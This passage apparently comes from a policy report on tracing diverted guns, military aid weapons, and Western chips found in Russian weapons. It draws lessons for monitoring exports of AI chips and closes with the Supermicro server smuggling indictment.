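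In 1998 about 1 percent of dealers accounted for more than half of the guns that ATF traced to active dealers. From 2000, ATF sent warning letters to dealers who had sold many guns that were traced soon after sale. The Smoking Gun, Everytown's news site, reports that the threshold was 10 such guns in a year until 2018, when ATF raised it to 25. Dealers who got the letter had to report the used guns they took in, so that ATF could find guns that had come back to a shop after their first sale. ATF used this information to trace more than 190,000 guns between 2000 and 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* (2026).

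That programme has stopped, at least for now. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, welcomed its end in June 2025 and complained that people had used the data to "name-and-shame" shops that had obeyed the law (The Outdoor Wire, 2025). ATF's director, Robert Cekada, has called it a pause while the bureau evaluates the programme. The industry has a point about raw counts, since a shop that sells 10,000 guns a year will have more traces than an equally careful one that sells 100. Dividing traces by sales would be fairer. But when the programme stopped, ATF also lost the reports on used guns, which had been useful whether or not the dealer had done anything wrong.

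### Police choose what to trace

ATF warns that the guns it traces "do not constitute a random sample" and do not represent all the guns criminals use. Police can request a trace for any reason. Asher (2026) notes in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* that nearly 10 percent of traces follow a violent crime and 7 percent a drug offence. Many of the others begin with illegal possession or a gun that somebody found.

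Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of the guns police recover are less than three years old, and that police submit 90 percent of these for tracing but only half of the older ones. Then 44 percent of the traced guns would be less than three years old, and the data would exaggerate how quickly guns reach criminals. Some police departments avoid this bias by tracing every gun they recover, but their data are still biased because police find some kinds of guns more easily than others. The 52 percent rise in trace requests between 2017 and 2023 may also be due as much to police habits as to crime.

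Selection bias is a serious problem in estimating where criminals get their guns. It is less serious for an inspector choosing which shop to visit, who can check the shop's books and discard a bad lead. Similarly, regulators could reasonably use a list of recovered AI chips to choose which distributors to audit, but not to estimate how many chips smugglers move.

### Guns that cross into Mexico

*Firearms Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that about 56,000 of the roughly 80,000 guns that Mexico recovered from 2014 to 2018 and submitted for tracing came from the United States. This 70 percent share matches GAO's earlier figure for 2009 to 2014. ATF's later tables show a similar share, 67.7 percent in 2020. A gun counts as US-sourced if a company made it in the United States or legally imported it there. The origin of the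 remaining guns is undetermined, so some of them may have passed through the United States too.

Mexico does not submit every recovered gun for tracing. When GAO investigated, only the federal Attorney General's Office could send requests through eTrace, and state prosecutors and the army did not always pass on what they had. ATF estimated that Mexican agencies had left 25,000 recovered guns untraced, and it knew of another 13,000 at one military installation. American officials in Mexico told GAO that most of the unreported guns they saw were also American, and that fuller data would not change the American share much.

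ATF could name the first buyer of only about 27,000 of the 56,000 American guns. Missing or invalid data in the request was again the most common reason for failure, accounting for 43 percent of incomplete traces. Incomplete or illegible dealers' records accounted for 34 percent.

GAO's figures also provide a rough check on the first condition, that someone finds the item. Mexico's government estimates that smugglers bring in 200,000 guns a year from the United States, and American officials told GAO they knew of no better estimate. Over the five years, ATF traced about 11,200 American guns a year, or 5.6 percent of that flow. It identified a buyer for about 5,400 a year, or 2.7 percent. These percentages are imprecise because guns recovered in one year may have crossed the border years earlier, and the 200,000 estimate is uncertain. Even if the true flow were half as large, about nine in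 ten smuggled guns would never reach ATF's tracing staff.

ATF inferred that cartels mostly get American guns second-hand, because about 24,000 of the 27,000 traced guns had a time to crime of more than a year. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a gun can cross the border the week after its sale and spend years with a cartel before anyone seizes it.

In 2021 Mexico sued several American gun makers and a wholesaler, arguing that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers. A 2005 American law shields gun companies from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products, but not if the company knowingly broke a gun law itself. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the makers had assisted.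 The makers also sold mostly to wholesalers, so they were a further step removed from any corrupt dealer.

Traces are the obvious evidence of which dealers supply traffickers, but Congress has restricted their release since 2003. The Trace (2024) reported that ATF cited such restrictions when it refused to give a researcher, John Lindsay-Poland, the purchase locations of guns recovered in Mexico and three Central American countries. He got the data after a years-long legal battle. According to the Texas Observer, the data showed that 29 percent of the guns of known origin recovered in Mexico between 2017 and 2021 came from Texas.

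### Operation Fast and Furious

Good records do not stop diversion if nobody acts on them. In late 2009, ATF agents in Phoenix began investigating a ring of straw purchasers, people who buy guns for others while declaring that the guns are for themselves. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2012 that more than 40 suspects bought about 2,000 guns for some $1.5 million. Dealers reported many of the sales to ATF as they happened. Agents entered the serial numbers in a database that alerted them whenever someone submitted one of the guns for tracing.

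The agents seized only about 100 of the guns. They wanted to reach the ring's leaders, since the ring would have replaced any straw purchasers they arrested. Prosecutors also told them they lacked the evidence to seize more. The agents did not tell the Mexican authorities, although they expected guns to reach Mexico.

On 14 December 2010, gunmen killed Brian Terry, a US Border Patrol agent, in southern Arizona. Investigators found two rifles at the scene. Within hours, ATF matched them to a straw purchaser it had already suspected when he bought them 11 months earlier. Agents arrested him the next day. In January 2011, prosecutors charged 20 people, most of them straw purchasers. By early 2012, police in both countries had recovered about 700 of the guns.

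The traces met almost none of the usual obstacles, since the marks were legible, the records were hours old and the dealers cooperated. But agents could learn a gun's location from the database only after someone else had found it. A register of AI chip serial numbers recorded at the point of sale would have the same limit, and officials who let a suspicious shipment proceed to catch a bigger smuggler would take the same risk.

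### Missing numbers and unrecorded sales

Forensic examiners can sometimes recover a serial number that a criminal has ground off. Stamping compresses the metal beneath the characters, which makes it react differently to acid from the metal around it. An examiner polishes the surface and applies acid, and the number may reappear long enough to photograph. The method fails if someone has ground below the compressed layer or drilled it out. Removed marks are a problem in ordinary crime, as in war zones, but a fairly small one. ATF found obliterated numbers on about 5 percent of the guns recovered in Mexico in 2018.

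Home-made guns are harder to trace because many never had a serial number, and some carry false or copied markings that send investigators after the wrong gun. People make them from kits or unfinished parts, or with 3D printers. Police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, partly because ATF taught police to recognise them. The Smoking Gun cites ATF figures of 54,722 for 2022 and 2023 together. Where police recorded a manufacturer's name, 88 percent of the guns involved one company, Polymer80, so officials had an obvious company to regulate.

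In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated certain gun kits as firearms, so sellers needed licences and had to put serial numbers on the kits, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described a kit that a novice had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The Court left open whether the rule could cover every kit or part, and the rule does not address guns people have already made.

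Private resale leaves the largest gap. Federal law doesn't require an unlicensed person who sells a gun from a private collection to record the sale or check the buyer's background, though some states do. Owners don't have to report thefts to the federal government either. In 2022 and 2023, where police knew who had possessed a traced gun, that person was someone other than the recorded buyer in 81 percent of cases. The recorded buyer may have been a straw purchaser, a victim of theft or an honest seller, and the shop's form doesn't show which. If the buyer says he sold the gun to a stranger for cash at a gun show, police have no record to check his story against.

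## American weapons supplied to Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

When the United States supplies weapons to a foreign army, its officials are supposed to keep counting them after delivery, whereas an American gun dealer's records end at the sale. Auditors found large gaps in the US records for Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

The three audits mostly concerned missing records, but news reports sometimes described those gaps as missing guns. A missing record means that the register has no entry for a weapon, or a faulty one, and the weapon may still be in the right depot. A weapon is missing if somebody has looked for it where it should be and failed to find it, though a soldier may have fired it or an explosion may have destroyed it. Diversion is proven only by good evidence that an unauthorised person has the weapon, such as a serial number read from a rifle in an insurgent's hands.

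### Iraq: 190,000 weapons missing from the books

Iraqi forces collapsed during an uprising in spring 2004, and the Americans rearmed them in a hurry. The command in charge had no central record of what it handed out until December 2005. GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007) compared the number of items that the command's former head had reported as issued by September 2005 with the number in the command's property books in January 2007, after staff had tried to recover the older records.

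| Item | Reported as issued | In the property books | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armour | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

The often-quoted figure of 190,000 weapons is the sum of the gaps for rifles and pistols, and is a little over half of the number reported as issued. It comes from subtracting one set of figures from the other, and nobody had searched Iraqi depots for the guns. The auditors could not fully establish how reliable the commander's totals were, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. RFE/RL's *U.S. Weapons Given To Iraqi Forces Reported Missing* (2007) nevertheless described all 190,000 as missing.

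Two orders from 2004 required American units to record serial numbers and get an Iraqi official's signature for each delivery. But they did not require anyone to combine these records, and the orders had lapsed by November 2005. Officials could not say exactly when, because a computer failure had destroyed that information. The command was also short of staff, and its distribution network was not fully working until mid-2005.

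The legal requirements were also in dispute. Congress had funded the programme outside the usual military aid budget, so some Pentagon officials concluded that the usual rules, including the registration of small arms, did not apply. By 2007 the command kept its records in spreadsheets. The one for the Iraqi defence ministry had 5,342 rows and 227 columns, more than 1.2 million cells, and staff looked for errors by hand.

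These gaps matter for tracing even if nobody stole a rifle. Suppose police seize an AK-47 from an insurgent in 2008 and its maker confirms selling it to the United States. If the property books have no entry for the rifle, nobody can tell whether an Iraqi unit lost it or it disappeared before reaching one.

### How officials count weapons after delivery

American law requires the government to monitor, as far as practicable, how foreign recipients use American weapons. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers transfers between governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales and includes checks before and after licensing.

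The strictest rules, called enhanced end-use monitoring, apply to items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. The list includes night-vision devices and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, but no ordinary rifles. In peacetime the procedure has four steps:

1. The American military service that supplies the item sends its serial number to a central database.
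2. American officials in the recipient country inspect the storage site and check each serial number within 90 days of the item's arrival.
3. They check every serial number again each year.
4. They report any item that has been lost or destroyed, and staff mark it as inactive in the database.

In the database, "delinquent" means only that nobody has recorded a check of the item in time.

American officials could not follow this procedure in Ukraine after February 2022, when most embassy staff left and the military suspended its inspections. In December 2022 the Pentagon wrote separate rules for war zones. Suppliers must send the serial numbers before shipment and, if conditions allow, American officials must count everything before it enters the war zone. The recipient's soldiers then do much of the counting. Ukraine agreed to count night-vision devices twice a year and other closely monitored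 items every quarter, and to report losses within four days.

Barcode scanners replaced handwritten receipts for many of these counts from November 2022. A scan records an item's type and serial number and uploads them to a contractor's system, and the data then goes to the Pentagon's database. This prevents copying errors, but the Pentagon still relies on the person doing the scanning.

### Afghanistan: two databases that disagreed

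The United States had supplied Afghan forces with more than 465,000 small arms by November 2013. After auditors criticised the record-keeping in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to register the serial number of every small arm it gave to Afghanistan. *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), a report by SIGAR, the American watchdog for reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, assessed the result.

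The SCIP database tracked shipments leaving the United States, and the OVERLORD database recorded arrivals in Afghanistan. The two were not linked, so staff typed in the data by hand. Of the 474,823 serial numbers in OVERLORD, 203,888, or 43 percent, lacked information or were duplicates. For example, 50,304 had no shipping or receiving date. OVERLORD also held 14,822 serial numbers that should have had a match in SCIP but did not.

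Many of these faults would not stop a trace. An entry with no shipping date can still show that the Afghan army received the rifle. Some duplicates were also genuine, since Pentagon records showed two different weapons with the number 178203. The auditors sent officials a list of the errors in January 2014, and by March the officials had cut the 14,822 mismatches to 1,136, which suggests that most were clerical.

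International Business Times nonetheless reported that more than 40 percent of the weapons had "gone missing". An audit manager told The Washington Times (2014) that there was no evidence of weapons reaching the black market, though the audit was not designed to look for such evidence.

The auditors checked some weapons themselves at four Afghan sites. They picked serial numbers from a list and searched for the weapons, which can reveal missing weapons. They also picked weapons from storage and searched for their serial numbers in the records, which can reveal missing records.

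| Site | Listed weapons found in storage | Stored weapons found in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Army central depot, Kabul | 2 of 10 | 23 of 44 |
| Army training centre, Kandahar | 39 of 39 | 34 of 34 |
| Police national depot | 26 of 39 | 37 of 37 |
| Civil order police unit, Kabul | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The two low results for listed weapons are weak evidence of loss because the auditors ran out of time at both depots. At the police depot they were looking for particular pistols in containers that held thousands. The samples were also small, and at the army depot the auditors took the weapons that were easiest to reach. The stronger evidence of a problem is that 21 of the 44 weapons they picked up at the army depot were not in the army's computer system.

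At the same depot, the stock book gave the wrong quantity for 8 of the 11 weapon types the auditors counted, a discrepancy of 551 weapons. Staff blamed recent deliveries and transfers to units in the field but could not produce the paperwork. They may well be right, but theft would leave the same discrepancy.

Routine American inspections were supposed to apply the same two tests to a tenth of each unit's weapons. But many units had no list of serial numbers to check against, and the Americans filed no reports for 2011. In February 2012, inspectors recorded 223 serial numbers at a police headquarters, where an officer told them that the police had drawn up the inventory three days after hearing of the inspection. Such a list cannot reveal earlier losses because it includes only the weapons still there. Inspectors could have compared it with OVERLORD, the American record of deliveries, but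 the auditors found no sign that inspectors had ever cross-checked serial numbers with it. Visits to buyers of AI servers can fail in the same way if the seller does not bring its own list of serial numbers.

Officials also had little power to act on what they found. The Afghan army had 83,184 more AK-47s than it needed, mainly because it had switched to NATO-standard rifles, and the Pentagon said it had no authority to take back the surplus. It could not order the Afghans to count their weapons either, though it agreed to consider making future deliveries conditional on regular counts, which would have given the Afghan government a reason to keep records.

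### Ukraine: late counts and fired missiles

The Ukrainian case concerns fewer and more valuable weapons than the other two. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) covered $1.699 billion worth of equipment subject to enhanced monitoring. On 2 June 2023, inventory counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of it, or 59 percent. The evaluation's scope did not include determining whether any of the equipment had been diverted.

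In a sample of 303 items, American officials had checked 15 in Ukraine and 47 at a logistics hub in a neighbouring country by March 2023, while Ukrainian soldiers had counted 73. Staff shortages and travel limits restricted the American checks. The share of items overdue for a check fell from 87 percent in February 2023 to 60 percent in June.

By May 2024 the share was 12 percent, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), although the total value of the equipment had grown to $2.6 billion. Ukraine's quarterly reports accounted for much of the improvement. Some gave the serial numbers of items that soldiers still had. Others listed items that soldiers had fired, lost or destroyed, which American staff then removed from the overdue list.

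A report that a missile has been fired is hard to check, because a fired missile leaves little to inspect. In 2022 and 2023, Ukraine also did not record the serial numbers of the Javelin and Stinger missiles it used. The evaluators thought soldiers had likely used many of the uncounted missiles from 2022 in combat. This is the most plausible explanation, given the intensity of the fighting, but a missile stolen in 2022 would have left the same gap in the database.

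Ukraine had also reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used that later turned up in its own inventory. Anyone who found one of these on the black market might have concluded from the database that soldiers had lost it in combat. However, the error suggests that Ukrainian units were correcting their reports when they found mistakes.

Weapons that other countries donated were harder to track. The United States must approve such retransfers of American-made weapons, but its officials did not always tell the people who kept the database. In a sample of 175 donated items, 52 had no inventory data. The database listed one batch of Stinger missiles and launch grips as sent to Ukraine, but American officials in the donor country believed that country had never sent them. Staff might have spent years looking for the missiles in the wrong country.

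Record-keeping on American weapons improved in Ukraine during the war but got worse in Israel. The Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the closely monitored items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). The inspector general blamed staff shortages and the changed conditions there. The two cases suggest that the quality of the records depends greatly on the recipient's willingness to count and report, and not only on whether there is fighting.

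DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) later examined the disposal of equipment that could no longer be used. Demilitarisation makes a weapon permanently unusable, so it affects whether an item that the database lists as destroyed could still reach someone else.

### What "no evidence of diversion" covers

The US military says it has found no credible evidence that anyone has illicitly diverted or misused the American equipment given to Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. This is evidence against large-scale theft, since journalists, police and intelligence services have had many chances to find it during four years of war.

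But the statement about diversion leaves out weapons captured in battle, which the military does not count as illicit diversion. Capture is the largest category in Conflict Armament Research's worldwide count. Ukraine reports known and suspected captures to the United States, so American officials have some idea of how often this happens.

Officials also have the least access to the places where equipment is most likely to be captured. Security rules keep the State Department staff who monitor police and border equipment away from the front, so they rely on partners to inspect it there. They have had no outside monitoring contractor since March 2023, though in mid-2026 they were looking for a new one.

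### Visits by the exporting country

Some European governments check a sample of exported weapons in person. After a Swiss hand grenade turned up in Syria in 2012, Swiss officials learned that the United Arab Emirates had bought such grenades years earlier and given some to Jordan. Switzerland then began requiring some buyers to accept inspections after delivery. Germany adopted a similar policy in 2015 and carried out its first inspection, in India, in 2017.

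A visit of this kind can be much cheaper than counting every weapon. Suppose a buyer received 1,000 rifles and has secretly passed on 100 of them. If inspectors choose 20 serial numbers at random from the exporter's sales records and ask to see those rifles, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the buyer has passed on only 20, the chance falls to about 33 percent. Visits are therefore likely to catch a government that gives away much of a shipment but will usually miss a soldier who sells a few guns.

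The inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves, and the buyer must be unable to put those numbers on other rifles, as smugglers have tried to do with AI servers. Inspectors cannot make a complete surprise visit to a foreign army's depot, because they need the host's permission to enter. The buyer can also say that the chosen rifles are with a unit at the front, which inspectors can reasonably accept for one rifle in a sample of 20 but not for ten.

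The Emirates had passed on the Swiss grenades long before one appeared in Syria, so only an early visit could have caught the transfer while the grenades might still be recovered. An early visit would miss any later retransfer, so an exporter that wants lasting assurance has to visit more than once.

### Radio tags and satellite trackers

Electronic tags could reduce the need for visits. The simplest kind, a passive radio tag, has no battery. A reader's radio signal powers the tag, which sends back its number. The range is from a few centimetres to several metres, depending on the type. Such tags could have saved the auditors in Afghanistan hours of searching for individual pistols in a full container, although metal interferes with the signal. But once a rifle leaves the depot, a passive tag provides no information until somebody brings a reader within range.

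A satellite tracker on a weapon works out its position from navigation satellites and sends it over a mobile network or through another satellite. This takes power, and a five-year battery would need replacing 13 times over a rifle's 70-year life. A chip in a data centre already has electricity and a network connection, so checking its location avoids this problem. Trackers also often lose their signal inside steel containers and underground stores, where armies keep many of their weapons, and a thief can block the signal by wrapping the weapon in foil. A tracker fixed to the outside is easy to remove, and one buried in the metal has trouble transmitting.

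The cost depends on how many weapons need trackers. If each tracker's connection cost $5 a month, a price made up for illustration, tracking the 465,000 small arms in Afghanistan would have cost about $28 million a year. The Pentagon had paid about $626 million for all the weapons and related equipment it supplied there over a decade. The practitioners in Grand-Clément's study also saw cost as a main obstacle.

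Soldiers may also object because an enemy with the right receiver may be able to find them if their rifles transmit, and even a passive tag may respond to an enemy's reader. A foreign army may also not want its supplier to know where its units are. A tracker is therefore easier to justify on a shipment than on a rifle. A crate of missiles travels for days or weeks, its owner can recover the tracker on arrival, and an unexpected stop could alert the sender in time to intervene.

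## Western electronics in Russian missiles and drones

Russian missiles and drones contain many foreign chips, which arms investigators already trace. Conflict Armament Research examines circuit boards from wreckage in Ukraine, using the same method it applied to Islamic State's weapons. Many of the parts left their factories after February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion and Western governments restricted sales. The traces often lead to distributors in Hong Kong and mainland China, and usually end there or with the next buyer.

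### What is printed on a chip

Chipmakers typically print their logo, a part number, a date code and often a lot code on a chip's plastic case. The part number identifies the model. The date code usually has two digits for the year and two for the week, so 2607 means the seventh week of 2026. The lot code identifies a production run, which can include thousands of identical chips. The smallest parts have room for only a few characters.

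These marks do not distinguish a chip from others in its lot, so a maker trying to trace one may find several possible buyers, as the producers of Islamic State's rockets did.

A date code is useful even if nobody answers a trace request, because it gives the earliest date the chip could have left the factory. On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone. It contained nearly 100 foreign components, according to a Ukrainian intelligence report described in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). Twelve had legible dates, seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. A diode with the date code 2607 had gone from the factory to a drone over Kyiv region in about six months.

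An early manufacturing date on a chip is much weaker evidence of diversion than a late one. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 from a Russian cruise missile, which could have spent decades in a warehouse. A late date shows that the chip was first sold after the restrictions began, but that may have been a lawful sale to a distributor in Hong Kong. Counterfeiters can also print any date, and manufacturers have confirmed that some of the recovered parts are fakes. Recent dates on parts from several makers in the same drone are stronger evidence of diversion.

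### What investigators have found

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found at least 450 types of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons systems, according to the institute's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). Euromaidan Press reported in *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022) that American companies appeared to have made 317 of these types.

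Conflict Armament Research counts individual parts, so its totals are larger. Its fullest account is the first half of *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a joint study with an export-control consultant. The organization's teams had recorded more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, bearing the marks of about 300 manufacturers. American brands accounted for a third of the parts in the Russian weapons and 48 percent of those in the Iranian drones and North Korean missiles. Investigators identified the brands of more than 1,400 parts in 20 drones of the Iranian Shahed 136 type, and all but 15 of those parts came from companies outside Russia and Iran.

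A brand does not show where a chip was made, since many companies design chips and pay factories in other countries to produce them. The samples also depend on how much of each weapon survived.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which keeps its own public database, had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian systems by early August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). The total grows as Ukraine examines more wreckage, so it cannot show whether Russia is using more foreign parts. But new weapons still contain them, including a small cruise missile with 93 foreign parts, 52 of them American, according to Mukhina's *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*, published in November 2026.

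A few of the parts are made by Nvidia, which sells a small computer module called Jetson that lets machines such as robots and cameras run AI models without a data centre. The Institute for Science and International Security described one in the Lancet-3 drone, where it processes images so that the drone can find and follow targets. In August 2026, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine) reported a newer module, the Jetson Orin, in a cruise missile. The agency said that the missile might be using AI. The module makes this possible, but its presence does not prove it.

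Nvidia released that Jetson model in 2023, a year after leaving Russia, so the module cannot have come from old Russian stock. Nvidia replied that used Jetsons are available through many resellers, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. After an earlier find, the company told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke export controls, but that would do little to deter someone selling a second-hand module.

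### One part from a North Korean missile

In 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined the navigation systems of three North Korean ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine, one in March and two in September. It identified two components from one European company, which the study with Hayes does not name.

The company found from its records that it had lawfully exported the parts to a distributor in Hong Kong. It made one in November 2017 and shipped it the next month, and made the other in March 2021 and shipped it that April. For the March missile, the investigators then identified three reported customers, all wholesalers in China.

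Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows on the China-North Korea border since at least 2009, and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was also a customer for the parts in the September missiles. The wholesalers are the last known holders. The records do not show which of them passed the parts on, or how the parts reached the North Korean factory that the investigators believe built the missile.

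Wholesaler B's reappearance partly makes up for the lack of serial numbers. If a maker has 1,000 customers and sells each lot to 20 of them at random, two lots will have 0.4 customers in common on average (20 × 20 ÷ 1,000), and three lots only 0.008. A company that bought from the lots of several recovered parts is therefore worth investigating. But large distributors buy from many lots, so they would appear often even if they were careful.

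Conflict Armament Research found that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. This contradicts the US commerce secretary's popular 2022 claim that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for parts, for which the investigators have found no evidence.

Components from one batch can also turn up in different wars. In 2023 investigators found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. United Nations experts had seen the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that both components came from a batch it had sent in 2017 to a Hong Kong company, which had named a Chinese electronics firm as the end user.

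### How many requests reach a buyer

No one has published the share of trace requests that led to a named buyer. Spleeters (2024), the deputy director of operations at Conflict Armament Research, told a US Senate subcommittee that the organisation had sent more than 1,000 requests about parts found in Ukraine and received more than 350 replies. The reply rate was probably about 35 percent, and the share of requests that led to a named buyer must have been lower because some replies contained almost nothing useful.

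The subcommittee's staff obtained records from four American chipmakers for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024):

| Company | Trace requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 23 in the two batches described | Within four months, with the distributor and end user where known |
| Intel | 31 answered, total unclear | After 1 to 14 months, and six or more in over two-thirds of cases |
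| Texas Instruments | More than 100 since August 2022 | None by July 2024 |
| Analog Devices | 20 | None by March 2024 |

When Conflict Armament Research asked Intel which distributors might have handled a part, Intel pointed to the public list on its website. Analog Devices later said it had contacted the organisation after learning that the US government trusted it, and had asked for the requests to be resent.

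Even companies willing to help may not know who uses their chips. Texas Instruments sold chips through its website without asking who would use them, and buyers only had to tick a box saying that the purchase was not for military use. When American officials asked about one buyer who appeared to be supplying Russia, the company could only point to the ticked box. Spleeters recommended that manufacturers require distributors to report whom they sell to, and consider waiving confidentiality clauses when their goods are found in weapons.

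### Priority lists, customs data and new routes

Most of these parts are ordinary goods that export-control officials had paid little attention to before 2022. Findings from the wreckage helped change that. The G7 countries and the European Union now share a Common High Priority List, which had 50 customs categories as of its February 2024 update. The top tier covers integrated circuits that Russia needs and cannot easily make. Conflict Armament Research checked parts from three types of weapon against the list and found that less than 10 percent were not on it.

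Because the list uses customs categories, officials can search trade data for the same goods. In early 2024 the Commerce Department gave the four American chipmakers customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales and distribution records. Each company found customers that might be supplying Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then found 11 more using commercial risk software. The Senate staff pointed out that a Ukrainian research centre, the KSE Institute, was already using similar data by June 2023, so the companies could have looked sooner.

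The United States also put more than 1,000 entities from over 35 countries on its trade blacklist for links to Russia's military. Russian buyers moved their orders elsewhere. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped importing from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. Another Russian supplier, Morion, came under American sanctions in October 2024 and European ones in February 2025. It still gets components through a Chinese company. When the study with Hayes was published, the United States had sanctioned that company but the European Union had not.

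The new routes are easiest to see in small countries. The four chipmakers' exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times higher. Their sales to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period but remained far larger, so shipments meant for Russia are harder to detect there. Hong Kong also lets people register a company without a physical office or a resident owner.

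Many intermediaries do not last long enough for sanctions to hurt them. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to the Finnish broadcaster Yle's analysis of customs data, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. More than 300 companies supplied them, most in a single transaction. The United States or the European Union later sanctioned nearly 80 of the suppliers, according to Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. The owners of short-lived intermediaries may still face punishment, and the chief executive of one Finnish intermediary has been charged with breaking sanctions.

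### Fewer parts, or dearer ones?

The KSE Institute estimated that Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods per month before the sanctions. Monthly imports fell to $565 million in the six months after the sanctions began, then recovered to an average of $932 million between January and October 2023, only 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level.

These figures are dollar values, so they reflect changes in both quantity and price. If, for illustration, sanctions had raised prices by 40 percent, $932 million would have bought what $666 million bought before, and the quantity would have fallen by 36 percent. The initial drop was probably real, since higher prices would have raised the total. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from additional parts rather than higher prices.

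Date codes provide some evidence on quantities. In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukraine recovered in August 2024, 29 percent of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those dated 2023 and 94 percent of those dated 2024. This looks like a real move away from foreign suppliers, at least for this model. Russian parts probably reach the factory sooner than smuggled ones, which would raise their share of the newest components, but the missile was built between April and June 2024, so most foreign parts from 2023 had had time to arrive. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported a similar shift in Iskander ballistic missiles between 2022 and 2025, without a visible loss of performance.

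Sanctions seem to have reduced Russia's use of foreign parts in some missiles, but its drone factories have kept buying them, perhaps at higher prices. Most drone parts whose makers investigators can identify still come from foreign brands, and Russia uses far more drones than missiles.

### Cheap parts and expensive accelerators

Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions, an average of about $11,000 each. An AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so one can be worth more than a whole consignment of these goods. If recording each resale cost a dollar per item, that would be more than the price of many diodes but trivial for an accelerator. Accelerators also have individual serial numbers, so a seller with complete records could identify one buyer, whereas the European company's records led to three.

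Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from Russian drones launched in 2025. Because each card has its own number, the operator could tell that they had been bought and activated in 2024. A chip's lot code cannot identify a single sale in this way, because every chip in the lot carries the same code.

Investigators have a large advantage in tracing cheap chips because Russia fires the weapons containing them into Ukraine, where the authorities can collect the wreckage. Investigators can't recover smuggled accelerators this way.

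## The Supermicro case: false servers and moved serial numbers

Smuggled servers don't turn up on battlefields as guns do, so officials and sellers usually check for diversion by visiting the declared buyer and looking for the servers it says it still has. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, of sending servers to China and fooling inspectors with thousands of non-working replicas. The real servers had serial numbers, but the evidence prosecutors have described is mainly camera footage and messages.

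### One buyer, $2.5 billion of servers

The main official account is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published when a Manhattan court unsealed the indictment. The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, while the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

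Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required American licence.

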